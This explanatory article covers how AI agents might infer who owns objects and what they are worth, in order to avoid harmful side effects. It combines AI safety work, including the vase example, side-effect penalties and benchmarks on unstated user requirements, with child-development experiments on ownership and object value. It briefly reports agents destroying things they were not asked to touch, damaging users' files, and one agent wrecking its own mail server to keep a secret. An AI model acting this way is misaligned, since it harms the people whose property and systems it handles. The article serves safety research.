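# How AI agents could infer who owns objects and what they are worth, in order to avoid harmful side effects

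## The problem of damage to things a machine was not told to protect

In AI safety research, a side effect is a change an agent causes that its task did not require. An agent here is any machine that chooses its own actions toward a goal, such as a household robot or a language model with access to somebody's files. Many side effects are harmless, but researchers are concerned about those that destroy or remove something a person cared about, usually because nobody had told the machine to protect it. Such damage is hard to prevent in advance because people can't list everything they care about, and because you can't tell just by looking at an object who owns it or why it matters to them. Children learn to judge both, and developmental psychologists have studied how. Computer scientists have developed methods that penalise an agent for changing the world and methods that estimate what people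 want.

### The box and the vase

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gave the problem its standard form. The paper lists five research problems about accidents with learning machines. In its example, a robot has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. According to the paper, a robot rewarded only for moving the box will probably knock over the vase.

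The example assumes reinforcement learning, which trains agents by trial and error to get a higher score. The *state* is the situation at a given moment, which here means where the robot, the box and the vase are and whether the vase is whole. An *action* is anything the agent can do in that state, such as rolling one step forward. The designer usually writes the *reward function*, which turns what happens into a number. A *policy* is the agent's rule for picking an action in each state. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward.

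Suppose the designer gives the robot 10 points for delivering the box and subtracts 1 point per step so that it doesn't dawdle. The straight route takes six steps and goes through the vase, while the route around it takes eight. The totals are 10 − 6 = 4 and 10 − 8 = 2, so the best policy breaks the vase even though nothing has malfunctioned. The score has no term for the vase, so breaking it loses no points, while going around it loses two for the extra steps.

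The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase. A penalty of 5 points lowers the straight route's total to −1, so the robot goes around. But if someone then runs a laptop cable across the longer route, the totals don't change, because the reward has no term for the laptop, and the robot drags it off its table. Amodei and colleagues give shorted sockets and damaged walls as further examples, and argue that there may be too many kinds of "vase" for a designer to feasibly find and penalise them all. The designer also has to choose the size of each penalty. Any penalty above 2 would have saved this vase, but to pick one the designer must already have judged that the vase is worth more than two steps of the robot's time.

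Amodei and colleagues suggest that the designer wanted the task done "subject to common-sense constraints on the environment". They compare the difficulty to the frame problem, an old problem in logic-based AI, in which a formal description of an action has to cover the countless things it leaves unchanged as well as the few it changes. They also argue that an arbitrary side effect is more likely to be bad than good, because people have already arranged their surroundings more or less to their liking. But they treat side effects as a proxy for harm to other people's interests, so a machine need not avoid a side effect that everyone likes.

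### What people leave out of a request

Short instructions mostly work between people because the speaker can count on the listener to fill in the rest. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains that when the listener is acting on someone else's behalf, legal rules about what authority an instruction reasonably implies also fill some of the gaps. In a machine, the same gaps leave the objective incomplete.

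Evidence from 2026 suggests that language models have not solved this problem, even though they take instructions in ordinary words and have been trained on a great deal of text about human life. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 48 computer tasks, running each model in four different "harnesses" (the software that feeds a model information and lets it use tools). When every restriction was spelled out, the agents finished 77.0% of runs and kept to the restrictions in 98.7%. When the restrictions were left unstated, the agents finished about as many runs (77.5%) but kept to the restrictions in only 4.7%. Part of this drop comes from the benchmark's design, because an agent can't be expected to follow a restriction it has no way of knowing or guessing, and the figures don't separate the guessable restrictions from the rest.

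*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tests whether agents meet requirements that users leave unstated. In each of its 205 scenarios, the agent could discover these requirements by checking its surroundings before acting. For example, a request to "delete old documents to free up space" implicitly excludes active projects and files that have no backup. The best model of early 2026 met all the requirements in 48.3% of scenarios. The failure rate overstates how often ordinary requests go wrong, because the paper excluded every scenario that all its frontier models passed. Newer models have since replaced the ones it tested. The results still show that a model can fail to look for relevant facts that are available to it. Outside such tests, agents have damaged other people's files and their own systems. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), one agent wrecked its own mail server to protect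 a secret.

### Ana's desk

The vase is in some ways too easy a case, because it gets broken by being in the way, and a robot that bumped into fewer things would do better. Amodei and colleagues give another example under a different problem, objectives that are impractical to check often. A robot cleaning an office should throw out things that probably belong to nobody and set aside things that might belong to someone, so it should treat a stray candy wrapper differently from a stray cellphone. Here the robot would do the damage by throwing something out, which is part of its job.

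An invented example has the same feature. Ana tells a robot to clear her desk and throw away what is not needed. On the desk are a worn toy rabbit she has had since infancy, a new toy rabbit of the same model with its tag still on, her colleague Ben's mug, and an empty delivery box.

| Object | What a camera records | What it does not record |
|---|---|---|
| Worn rabbit | A small soft toy, faded, with thin fur | That Ana has had it since infancy and would accept no other in its place |
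| New rabbit | The same toy, clean, with a shop tag | Who bought it and for whom |
| Mug | A mug within reach of Ana's chair | That Ben owns it |
| Delivery box | Open cardboard with nothing inside | Whether Ana means to send the new rabbit back in it |

A robot that sorted objects by condition would keep a new toy rabbit and throw away an old one along with a worn box. Wear can mean that an object is rubbish or that someone has loved it for thirty years, and the robot can't tell which from a single image.

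Roboticists know about this limit. *EgoAsk* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) states that current vision-language models (models that take in images as well as text) recognise objects well but cannot reliably infer from appearance alone who owns them or how a person uses them. This claim is based on earlier studies; the paper's own experiment compared ways for a robot to learn such facts from its user. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the difficulty to the physical world itself. A coding agent can read its whole environment as text, whereas a robot gets a "local, momentary slice" and finds no stored record of the rest. The room-tidying task in *RobotAgentBench* (2026) avoids the problem by giving the robot a "household memory" that specifies where belongings go and how to sort the waste. That is a sensible way to test tidying, but Ana's robot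 lacks those facts.

### Ownership and possession

Ownership is a socially recognised relation between a person and a thing, and it gives the owner rights that other people lack. Friedman's *Ownership* (2025) describes three that theorists often name: to use the thing, to exclude others from using it, and to transfer it by gift or sale. Theorists disagree about whether exclusion is the core of ownership or whether ownership is a loose bundle of rights, none of them essential. A robot at a desk can usually ignore this disagreement. For everyday objects, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property and Ownership* (2004) observes, even young children understand that if a pen is mine, you may not take or damage it without my consent.

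The duty covers more than damage. Nancekivell, Millar and colleagues point out in *Ownership Rights* that looking through a stranger's diary without permission may be unacceptable even though it leaves the diary unchanged. An agent that tracked only physical change would miss this offence.

Possession means holding or using a thing at the moment, whether or not one owns it. If Ana is drinking from Ben's mug, she possesses it and he owns it. Bertram (2013) writes in *Property in the Moral Life of Human Beings* that ownership "is not an observable property of objects", and it can pass from one person to another without the object moving or looking any different. If Ben had given Ana the mug yesterday, a picture of the desk today would look the same. Hobbes thought that without a state there could be only possession, lasting as long as someone was strong enough to keep the thing. Bertram rejects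 Hobbes's view that property depends on the state, but it is still useful to distinguish possession, which is a physical fact about who has hold of what, from ownership, which depends on what other people recognise. A person can also *feel* that they own something without owning or possessing it. Friedman's example is a library regular who comes to think of one table as "my spot", though nobody else would back the claim. Ana might feel that way about the mug after a few months.

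Owners can also give other people permission to do what would otherwise be wrong. Ana's instruction gives such permission. It can cover her rabbits, and the box if it is hers, but not the mug, because she has no right to have Ben's things thrown away, however she words the request.

### Function and hidden value

Ownership does not protect the worn rabbit, because its owner, Ana, gave the order to discard what is not needed. If "needed" means useful for work, the order includes the rabbit, because it has no function on a desk and the new rabbit better serves whatever function a toy rabbit has.

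Ana's old rabbit is worth protecting because it has hidden value, which is what an object is worth to someone beyond its visible features and function. Gelman and Echelbarger (2019), in *Children, Object Value, and Persuasion*, argue that even young children think of things as having a reality that does not show on the surface. The rabbit's hidden value comes from its history: where it came from, who has had it and what has happened to it. That history makes the rabbit non-fungible, so Ana could not swap it for the identical copy sitting next to it without loss. If the robot throws away the new rabbit by mistake, Ana loses the price of a toy and can buy another.

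Hidden value is narrower than the endowment effect, the tendency to value a thing more because one owns it. People typically want more money to sell a coffee mug they have been given than they would have paid to buy it. Ben may feel that way about his mug and still be content with a replacement. Throwing away the mug wrongs Ben even if he hardly cares about it, whereas throwing away the worn rabbit is a heavy loss to the person who gave the order.

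### Three positions

Two offices can produce the same image even though the mug in the first is Ben's and the mug in the second is Ana's, and she is done with it. A policy that takes only the image as input has to choose the same action in both, so if it throws the mug away, it does wrong in the first office. To avoid this, the robot can get more information from memory, from watching who uses what, or from general knowledge about people and their things. It can also choose an action that is tolerable in both offices, such as leaving the mug alone or asking about it. How well each approach works is disputed. Because a robot that never moves breaks nothing, any assessment of these approaches also has to count whether the desk gets cleared.

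On one view, an agent must infer ownership and value to avoid harmful side effects. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) takes a strong version of this view, saying that the agent has to "understand the value of everything in its environment" relative to the importance of its goal. For example, it may knock over a vase to save a life, but not an inhabited building. If this is right, a robot that knows nothing about Ana and Ben will eventually throw away something it shouldn't or leave the desk full. The view would be wrong if a robot could handle all four objects well without such knowledge and without too great a burden.

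A weaker view holds that inference helps but is not necessary. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) reports that simulated agents avoided many side effects by preserving their ability to score well on a single randomly generated reward function, which contained no information about what anybody wanted. They did not avoid all side effects, and knowledge of people might help with the rest. It could also make such agents less cautious than they would otherwise need to be. For example, a robot might put every object it was unsure about in a drawer, but it could put fewer there if it knew who owned them and what they meant to their owners.

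Others would say that general caution or asking is enough. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small simulated test environments, calls for a "general heuristic" against side effects instead of a list of every constraint. For Ana's robot, the heuristic might be to bin only what is plainly waste and ask about the rest. But the robot must still judge what is plainly waste, and if it is confident that the worn rabbit is rubbish, it will not ask. Huang and colleagues found that agents rarely ask when restrictions are unclear. They estimate that full answers to the questions the agents did ask would have raised compliance with unstated restrictions only from 4.7% to 9.4%. Those agents had no special training to ask, however, so the figure is a poor guide to what a machine built to ask could do. Questions also take up people's time. Amodei and colleagues expected that a cleaning robot could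 check with the office staff only occasionally. When Hu and colleagues had a robot ask 18 people questions while they tidied, 11 ranked that method first among three, though some complained about the interruptions.

The last two views can agree on much of what happens on the desk. They disagree about whether building in knowledge about Ana and Ben is still worthwhile when the robot is already careful and asks questions. That depends on how much undone work and how many interruptions the knowledge would still spare them.

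## Experiments on how children work out who owns what

A small child has much the same problem as Ana's robot. The child has to behave properly in a house full of other people's things, with nothing to show who owns each one. Developmental psychologists have identified several cues that children use to work out ownership, and roughly the age at which they begin to use each cue.

Researchers usually act out a short story with two dolls and a toy, then ask the child whose toy it is. A child who is guessing will name the right doll about half the time, so researchers check whether an age group does better than that. A group that doesn't is "at chance", which can mean that all the children guessed, or that half of them firmly held one view and half the other.

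### Who had it first

If preschoolers see a boy play with a ball and then a girl play with it, they tend to say the ball is the boy's. Friedman and Neary (2008), in *Determining who owns what*, ran five experiments on this "first possession heuristic", the rule of thumb that the first person to have a thing owns it. Three- and 4-year-olds followed the rule, but 2-year-olds did so only if the toy lay between the two characters when they were asked. One experiment ruled out that children just pick whichever character they first associate with the toy. In another, 3- and 4-year-olds had trouble dropping the rule even when they had evidence that the first possessor was not the owner, but the last experiment found that they could do so in at least some situations.

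A child might follow this rule because she thinks having a thing first makes it yours, or because she treats early possession as a clue to something that happened before the story began, such as the boy's parents buying him the ball. *First possession, history, and young children's ownership judgments* (Friedman, van de Vondervoort and colleagues, 2013) supports the second explanation. In one experiment, 85 children aged 3 to 5 relied on first possession only when it was informative about the past. In another, 32 five-year-olds used information about who had touched an object before, but ignored information about who would touch it later.

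A robot that recorded the first person it saw with each object as its owner would be copying the rule without the reasoning behind it. If someone switched the robot on at noon, it might well see Ana with Ben's mug before it saw Ben with it, and wrongly conclude that the mug was Ana's.

### What people say against who holds the thing

People often say who owns a thing, and very young children can use such remarks. *Possession is not always the law* (Blake, Ganea and Harris, 2012) describes an experiment in which 12-month-olds gave the right ball to whichever adult asked for "my ball". Such remarks are harder to use when they conflict with what the child sees, for example if Ana were drinking from the mug while a colleague said it was Ben's.

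Blake and colleagues tested 391 children, mostly between two and a half and six, at a science museum. In the first experiment (84 children), a ball lay halfway between two dolls, Sally and Billy. Either the experimenter said "That's Sally's ball" or the Sally doll said "That's my ball". Every age group picked the right doll more often than chance. In the second experiment (228 children), Billy was playing with the ball while the experimenter said that it was Sally's. The 2- and 3-year-olds chose at chance, while the 4- and 5-year-olds mostly chose Sally. In the third experiment (79 children), Sally claimed the ball herself, and only the 5-year-olds, as a group, reliably believed her.

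Each child answered four questions about stories in which the words and the scene conflicted. Blake and colleagues sorted the 307 children from the last two experiments by whether at least three of their four answers matched the same source, either the words or the scene.

| Age | Mostly chose the stated owner | Mostly chose the doll with the toy | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21% | 31% | 48% |
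| 3 | 36% | 28% | 36% |
| 4 | 54% | 24% | 22% |
| 5 | 81% | 4% | 15% |

Only some 2-year-olds seem to confuse holding with owning. Nearly half had no steady preference for what they were told or what they saw. Young children also don't seem to favor whatever they learn first, because hearing the statement before or after seeing Billy play made no significant difference. Nancekivell, Van de Vondervoort and Friedman, in *Young Children's Understanding of Ownership*, say that even 3-year-olds put testimony above possession, partly on the basis of a different experiment. In Blake and colleagues' data the 3-year-olds did not do so as a group, so four looks like the safer estimate.

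### Who gives permission, and who did the work

Owners decide whether other people may use their things, so a person who gives or refuses permission is probably the owner. Four- and 5-year-olds reason this way when one character in a story allows or forbids another to use an object. Nancekivell and colleagues report that older 3-year-olds do too. Younger 3-year-olds choose at random. This cue would be useful to an office robot that overheard Ben telling Ana she can borrow the mug.

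Work is a less dependable cue. Kanngiesser, Gjersoe and Hood (2010), in *The Effect of Creative Labor on Property-Ownership Transfer*, had an experimenter and a participant borrow pieces of modelling clay from each other. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *An intuitive sense of property*, the participants were 3- and 4-year-olds and adults, and each side began with its own set of clay animals. The borrower then cut the clay into a new shape, snipped a bit off or just held it. Participants were more likely to say the clay now belonged to the borrower if the borrower had made something new out of it. How long the borrower handled the clay had no effect, and turning it into a different kind of thing had only a secondary effect.

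The adults showed this effect much more weakly than the children and were more inclined to say that the object still belonged to its original owner. They had good reason to, since a mechanic who repairs your bicycle doesn't become its owner. An AI agent that gave work as much weight as a 4-year-old does might conclude that it owned a document it had rewritten for Ana and could therefore delete it.

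### Where a thing lies

All of these cues require the child to have seen or heard something about the particular object, and nobody has time to learn the owner of every object separately. In *The Development of Territory-Based Inferences of Ownership*, Goulding and Friedman (2018) asked whether children also use location, for example by guessing that a chair belongs to the person whose yard it is in. They ran six experiments with 504 children aged 3 to 5.

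In the first experiment, 28 3-year-olds saw a picture of two houses with a man called Ben in front of his own. On each lawn were a chair, a lawnmower, a tree and some flowers. The children said that Ben owned the things on his own lawn 91% of the time, and denied that he owned the neighbour's things 65% of the time. To test whether children were just choosing whatever was near Ben, Goulding and Friedman told another 28 children that Ben was visiting his neighbour, so he was on the neighbour's lawn. These children still said that he owned the things in his own yard (92%), but they were at chance about the neighbour's things.

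Children applied the idea even to things that Ben had done nothing to get. When seeds blew onto both lawns and grew while he was away, children were more likely to say that he owned the plants on his side. Four- and five-year-olds also said that he owned a diamond and a gold nugget buried under his grass without his knowledge, though a little less readily than they did for things he knew about.

The experiments most relevant to Ana's desk involved a dog that carried objects from one person's yard to another's. Goulding and Friedman put each owner in front of their house and asked 84 children who owned each object after the dog had moved it. Three-year-olds mostly named the owner of the yard it was now in (60% of answers). Four-year-olds mostly named the owner of the yard it had come from (76%), and 5-year-olds did so nearly always (91%). In the last experiment, the dog sometimes brought an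 object from somewhere "far away". Five-year-olds mostly denied that it belonged to the man on whose lawn it landed, even though they didn't know whose it was, while 4-year-olds answered at chance.

A robot that went only by location would assume that Ben's mug was Ana's because it was on her desk, just as a 3-year-old assumes that a ball belongs to the owner of the lawn it is on. The robot would do fairly well in most of the office, because most things on a person's desk belong to that person, but it would throw out Ben's mug. To avoid this mistake, it would need to have seen the mug arrive or have some other reason to think that it came from elsewhere.

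### What sort of thing it is

Children also guess who owns an object from what kind of object it is. According to a 2013 review by Nancekivell and colleagues, children from about age 3 judge that a doll belongs to a girl rather than a boy and that a computer belongs to an adult rather than a child. When such a stereotype is strong, children rely on it over who possessed the object first. At the time of the review, nobody knew whether children would accept that a doll belonged to a boy who had received it as a gift. This matters because stereotypes lead to wrong guesses when the owner is unusual.

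Three-year-olds already expect human-made objects to have owners more often than natural ones, including objects they have never seen before. Nancekivell and colleagues suggest that children may be reasoning about history here too, since someone must have made the object and making something is one way to come to own it. This rule would distinguish a crayon from a seashell, but it would not help decide whether anyone still owns the delivery box on Ana's desk or a candy wrapper on the floor, which people made and may no longer want. The closest these experiments come to testing rubbish is Goulding and Friedman's study, in which 4- and 5-year-olds were less willing to say that Ben owned a row of ugly plants than the beautiful flowers beside it, perhaps because they thought he would soon get rid of the ugly plants.

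### One of several identical things

Ana's two rabbits are the same model, and a person who owns one of several identical things has to keep track of which one it is. *Exploring the Influence of Object Similarity and Desirability on Children's Ownership Identification* (Hartley and Bird, 2022) describes how Gelman and two colleagues tested this in 2012. The experimenter showed 2-year-olds, 3-year-olds and adults three objects, gave one to the participant and kept one, then asked which was whose. The objects were either different toys, indistinguishable toys such as three taxis, or a mix in which the participant got something dull, such as a wooden cube, and the others were a toy train and a toy motorcycle. Three-year-olds and adults did better than chance in all three cases. Two-year-olds succeeded when the toys were different, but they lost track of identical ones and had trouble recognising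 the dull object as their own, which suggests that at that age wanting an object still interferes with knowing whose it is.

In *Tracking the Actions and Possessions of Agents*, Gelman, Noles and Stilwell (2014) tested whether ownership makes children watch an object more closely than any other special fact about it would. They showed 48 three-year-olds and 56 adults sets of three unfamiliar objects that were either identical or differed only in colour. The experimenter said of one object either "This is yours" or "This is a sarn", a made-up word, and then shuffled the three in full view. Picking at random would have given 2 right out of 6. The children averaged 4.5 when the object was theirs and 2.8 when it had a name, while the adults were nearly perfect either way. After a delay, the children still did better than chance with the objects they owned, but not with the named ones.

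The comparison with names is a little unfair, because a word like "sarn" normally applies to every object of its kind, so a child who points to one of the other two hasn't clearly made a mistake. Still, the children did keep track of identical-looking objects after hearing a single sentence about ownership.

Once an object has been out of sight, watching is no longer enough to identify it, and one has to look for traces of its history. In five studies with 169 children aged 3 to 5 and 97 college students, Gelman, Manczak and colleagues (2016, *Children Seek Historical Traces of Owned Objects*) found that both groups tried to pick out an owned object from others by searching for hidden marks it had picked up during handling. They didn't search for marks when the object looked different from the rest. A robot with a good camera could use the worn fur on Ana's rabbit in the same way, provided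 it took into account that the rabbit has a history.

Hartley and Bird gave a slightly modified version of the three-object task to 20 autistic children and 20 typically developing children. They matched the groups on the number of words the children understood, so the autistic children were older on average (7.7 years against 4.7). The typically developing children did better than chance in every condition. The autistic children did not reliably pick out their own object when it was the dull one, or the experimenter's object when all three were identical. Overall, they were less accurate than the typically developing children, and the difference was clearer for their own objects than for the experimenter's.

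An earlier study by Hartley's group found roughly the reverse, with autistic children as accurate as other children about their own things but less accurate about other people's. Groups of 20 children are too small to support firm conclusions from either pattern. But the groups had similar vocabularies, so vocabulary is unlikely to explain the difference.

### Gifts and thefts

A gift and a theft can look alike because both move an object from one person to another, but only the gift changes who owns it. Blake and Harris (2009), in *Children's understanding of ownership transfers*, told 179 children aged 2 to 5 two stories. In one, Jill takes a toy horse from her bedroom, wraps it and gives it to Sarah at Sarah's birthday party. In the other, Billy takes his toy bus to the park, and John takes it while Billy is away getting a drink of water. The children then said whose toy it was at the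 end, who could take it home and whether the new holder had to give it back.

Every age group did better than chance on the theft story. On the gift story, the 2-year-olds did worse than chance because they thought that Jill still owned the horse, the 3-year-olds were at chance, and the 4- and 5-year-olds were above it. Half of the 2-year-olds and 29% of the 3-year-olds sided with the first possessor in almost every answer to both stories. This makes the youngest children's success on the theft story much weaker evidence that they understand theft, because a child who believes that things always go back to whoever had them first would also get every theft right.

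The share of children who got at least five of the six answers right is a fairer measure. It was 19% at age 2, 37% at 3, 42% at 4 and 73% at 5. Blake and Harris then retold the stories with adult characters to 96 other children. The 5-year-olds did nearly as well as before (64%), but only 26% of the 4-year-olds got at least five right. A third of the 4-year-olds let whoever ended up with the object keep it, even a thief. Blake and Harris plausibly suggest that this is because 4-year-olds have seen adults take things away from children but have rarely, if ever, seen an adult punished for stealing.

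Younger children may understand gifts better than this suggests. Blake and Harris describe two earlier experiments by Friedman and Neary in which 3- and 4-year-olds were unsure who owned an ordinary gift but tended to say that a visibly wrapped present belonged to the person who received it. In the birthday story, the experimenter only described the wrapping and emphasized that the toy came from the giver's own bedroom.

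Blake and Harris suggest that refusing to recognise any transfer may be a "safe default" for a child who gets confusing feedback about who owns what. It would also be safe for a robot, up to a point. If Ben has given the mug to Ana, a robot that still treats it as Ben's will leave it alone, and the result is an unwanted mug left on a desk. But the robot might also carry the mug back to Ben every evening, even though it now belongs to Ana.

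### Owners against users

Young children consider ownership when they judge who should get to use an object. In a story described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Property Values*, a girl is making a card with a crayon that belongs to a boy, and he wants it back. Children from 3 to 7 mostly said that he should have it, while many adults let the girl carry on. When the crayon belonged to the teacher instead, both children and adults said that the girl should keep using it. This shows that the children sided with the boy because he owned the crayon, not simply because they were against whoever had it.

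The crayon story comes from *Young Children Give Priority to Ownership When Judging Who Should Use an Object* (Neary and Friedman, 2014), a study of 269 children and 154 adults. Children sided with owners more than the adults did, but those aged 4 and over set the owner's rights aside when respecting them would have meant letting harm happen. So four-year-olds already treat ownership as a strong reason that can be outweighed by a stronger one. Children can also be stricter than adults about what owners may do with their property. Nancekivell and colleagues cite a study in which 4- and 5-year-olds sometimes denied that owners should modify their own property or use it in a new way.

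Some experimenters have looked at what children do as well as what they say. Of the experiments here, the closest to the robot's task tested 2- and 3-year-olds. A puppet threatened to take an object away or throw it in the garbage. *Property Values* reports that children of both ages objected when the object was theirs but not when it was the puppet's. Only the 3-year-olds objected on behalf of another person. Nancekivell and colleagues point out that the 2-year-olds may have known the puppet was doing wrong but not cared enough to step in.

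### The order in which these abilities appear

The table lists the age at which a group of children first showed each ability fairly reliably. The ages come from different tasks, and an easier task can make an ability seem to appear a year earlier.

| Age | What children could do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Hand the right ball to the adult who asks for "my ball" |
| 2 | Name an owner from a statement that nothing contradicts; protest when a puppet takes their own things |
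| 3 | Judge by first possession, by whose yard a thing is in and by the kind of thing it is; find their own toy among identical ones; protest on another person's behalf |
| 4 | Believe a third party's statement over the sight of someone holding the toy; trace a moved object back to where it started; accept that a gift changes the owner; put preventing harm above ownership |
| 5 | Tell gifts from thefts among adults as well as children; doubt that a thing from far away belongs where it landed |

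It is puzzling that 3-year-olds ignored the ball's past when the dog carried it across the road, because they could follow their own toy through a shuffle of identical ones, which also takes memory for an object's past. One difference is that the experimenter had told them which toy was theirs, whereas they had to infer the ball's first owner from the yard and remember it after the ball moved. Perhaps 3-year-olds can remember who owns something when they have been told, but struggle when they have only inferred it. None of these experiments tested this directly.

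### Quarrels, corrections and where the knowledge comes from

Children may learn who owns what by fighting over toys and having their parents settle the disputes. Blake and Harris cite observations that most conflicts between children from 2 to 5 are about property. By 9 months, infants protest when another child takes something from them. In one set of observations, children of about three and a half resisted less when the child trying to take a toy had previously had it, while 18-month-olds resisted equally either way.

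Parents teach the rule poorly. In families with a 2-year-old and a 4-year-old, they backed the child who had the toy first and the child who had it now about equally often, whatever had started the quarrel. When pairs of toddlers played at home in front of their mothers, according to Blake and colleagues, each mother tended to favour the other's child no matter whose toy it was. This is polite, but it teaches children almost nothing about ownership. The children's own claims don't help much either, since 2-year-olds in these quarrels tended to shout "mine" even about toys that weren't theirs.

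Blake and colleagues think children may learn at home to discount what people say about ownership, then learn to trust it at preschool, where phrases like "Billy's locker" are reliably true. If so, children who spend more time outside the home should start trusting such statements earlier. The study didn't measure that, but it did record children's siblings. In one experiment, 4-year-olds with an older sibling relied more on statements about ownership, but the effect disappeared in the combined data.

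Friedman argues instead that children can hardly have learned from adults to side with owners, since children do so more strongly than adults. Science News' *Kids own up to ownership* quotes his suggestion that adults may instead teach children when it is appropriate to disregard ownership, which fits the mothers' behaviour rather well. But a child who had learned the rule from adults and not yet its exceptions would also apply it more strictly than they do, so this difference doesn't settle where the rule comes from.

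### Children in other places

Most of these experiments tested children in North America and Britain, often from middle-class families. In *Ownership reasoning in children across cultures*, Rochat, Robbins and colleagues (2014) used the same set of stories to test 176 children, aged 3 or 5, from seven groups: a richer and a poorer group in Atlanta, a university daycare in Shanghai, a village in Vanuatu, richer and poorer groups in Rio de Janeiro, and children living on the streets of Recife. In each story, two dolls quarrelled over an object, and in all but one story the experimenter mentioned something that might favour one of the dolls.

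| What might favour one doll | Children who chose that doll |
|---|---|
| It had made the object | 84% |
| It had lived near the object and saw it every day | 76% |
| It was poor and the other doll was rich | 66% |
| It grabbed the object first, after the other had seen it first | 48% |
| Nothing (the doll on the child's left) | 53% |

Across sites, children most consistently treated making an object as a reason for owning it. Among 5-year-olds, the share who chose the maker as the owner ranged from 79% in Vanuatu to 100% in one of the Brazilian groups, though with 9 to 17 children per group, several of these results were only marginally significant. Most groups of 3-year-olds chose the maker about as often as expected by chance.

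Rochat and colleagues expected first contact to be the most universal cue, but it did no better than chance. However, this result does not show that the first possession heuristic fails.

In the story, one doll claimed to have seen the object first and the other claimed to have touched it first, so children who cared about being first could reasonably have favored either doll.

Other results differed sharply by place. When the object could be split into equal halves, 42% of the Shanghai children split it at least once, compared with 3% of the children in Vanuatu and 5% of those on the streets of Recife. Rochat and colleagues had predicted that the Vanuatu children, who live in a small village where people share a great deal, would be especially inclined to split it.

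Evidence on the single cues is also mixed. Li, Ni and colleagues (2021), in *Chinese preschoolers' ownership reasoning based on first possession heuristic*, found that both younger and older children between 3 and 6 relied on first possession when a story about a discovered object offered no other cue. But Kanngiesser, Rossano and Tomasello (2015) reported that the heuristic emerged late in a small-scale culture. In Japan, the effect of creative work varied with age and task. Kanngiesser, Itakura and Hood (2014), in *The effect of labour on ownership decisions in two cultures*, found that Japanese preschoolers, but not adults, gave an object to its maker when participants had made objects themselves. When participants watched videos of other people's disputes, adults favoured the maker but preschoolers did not.

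Children in very different places seem to share some starting assumptions about ownership. The most widely supported is that a person who makes an object owns it. But how much weight children give each cue, and at what age, varies enough that a robot tuned on the judgments of museum visitors in Boston could misjudge who owns what in a household in Osaka.

### What a story about two dolls leaves out

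In nearly all of these experiments, an adult either told the child who owned something or asked. Goulding and Friedman asked "Is it Ben's chair?" instead of "Whose chair is it?" in most of their experiments, so as not to imply that every object had an owner. But even that question prompts the child to think about ownership. A robot told to clear a desk gets no such prompt, and a child who answers perfectly when asked might not think about ownership at all while tidying up.

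Children also find it easier to answer questions about ownership than to act on the answers. Blake and colleagues proposed a test in which children would either see another child playing with an attractive toy or hear that it belonged to that child, and the researchers would record whether they left it alone. This would also fix a weakness in their own stories, where the experimenter always said aloud that Billy was playing with the ball, so they never tested the sight of possession alone against a verbal statement of ownership.

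The experiments also involve few objects. A typical story has one toy, which is new to the child, and two possible owners. Blake and Harris note that research has concentrated on single objects and that nobody knew how children would think about a large set of them. An office has hundreds of objects and perhaps a dozen possible owners, some of whom have left, and cues will often point to different owners of the same mug.

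## Experiments on why children value objects beyond their use

The robot could know that Ana owns both rabbits without knowing that she could replace only one of them. Some experiments test what children themselves value in an object besides its looks and its use, while others test what children think *other people* value. A robot at Ana's desk has to judge what things are worth to other people. Having favourites of one's own isn't enough for that, since a child who screams for her blanket may have no idea that her brother feels the same way about his. Most of the research has measured what children value for themselves, but it is still useful for designing a machine because it shows which facts about an object change what it is worth to somebody.

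### Attachment objects and their copies

Many young children have what psychologists call an attachment object, a blanket or soft toy that they want more than anything else they own. Gelman and Echelbarger cite estimates that about 60% of middle-class American children have one. By age 4 or 5, many children believe that they have had theirs since they were babies and that they named it themselves.

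These attachments form early. In *Attachment to inanimate objects and early childcare*, mothers of about 500 pairs of twins said whether each child had an object they carried almost everywhere and found hard to part with. Only five children who had no such object at age 3 had one at age 5. Even infants treat some things as special. In *Human infants can override possessive tendencies to share valued items with others*, parents brought in something their infant treasured, a stuffed animal in about two-thirds of cases. Of 48 infants, 33 acted possessively over the treasured object, compared with 16 over an ordinary object and 16 over food.

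Hood and Bloom (2008), in *Children prefer certain individuals over perfect duplicates*, tested whether children love these things for qualities a perfect copy would share, such as softness or colour. They showed preschoolers a machine that could supposedly copy any object. It was really a conjurer's cabinet with an accomplice behind a screen, according to the University of Bristol's *Why children love their security blankets*. Each child had brought an object from home and could choose the original or the copy. Children who had brought an attachment object were much more likely to want the original than those who had brought an ordinary favourite toy.

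Accounts differ on how many children with an attachment object refused to let the experimenter put it in the machine. Gelman and Echelbarger write that most refused. Hood, quoted by the University of Bristol, says that a quarter did and that most of the others wanted the original back afterwards. Hood ran the study, so his figure is probably the better one.

A child might also have refused because she didn't trust the machine, and a bad copy of a blanket would be worse than a bad copy of a toy car. Hood and Bloom ran a second experiment with objects that did not belong to the children, so this objection applies less to it. They asked 6- and 7-year-olds about a metal spoon that had once belonged to Queen Elizabeth II and an exact copy of it. The children often valued the Queen's spoon more, but they showed no such preference when the original was special only because it was made of precious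 metal.

In *Young children's preference for unique owned objects*, Gelman and Davidson (2016) asked 36 three-year-olds to choose between an old toy or blanket of their own and a brand-new, more attractive one of the same type. The children preferred their own. When they had never seen either toy before, they did not prefer the old one, so they weren't just fond of worn things.

Children sometimes seem to value the dirt on a favourite object. Gelman and Echelbarger mention reports that children protest when a parent washes an attachment object. A parenting website they quote advises buying an identical spare early and swapping the two from time to time, because otherwise the spare won't smell or feel the same and the child will notice. In an experiment by Diesendruck and Perez, children were more willing to lend a favourite object to a bad character once someone had thoroughly cleaned it.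 Gelman and Echelbarger take this as a sign that children think the object contains something of themselves. A robot that washed Ana's rabbit could therefore do harm even if the rabbit was undamaged and looked better afterwards.

### What owning a thing adds

Most of a child's belongings are not attachment objects, but the endowment effect may still make them worth more to the child than identical things she does not own.

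Some economists have suggested that the endowment effect is a mistake that practice at buying and selling should correct. Harbaugh, Krause and Vesterlund (2001), in *Are Children Better Behaved Than Adults?*, found that the effect did not shrink even with large increases in age. According to *Endowment effect in capuchin monkeys* (Lakshminarayanan, Chen and Santos, 2008), 6-, 8- and 10-year-olds in the experiment received a toy and could trade it for another of equal value. Like adults in similar experiments, the children were reluctant to trade.

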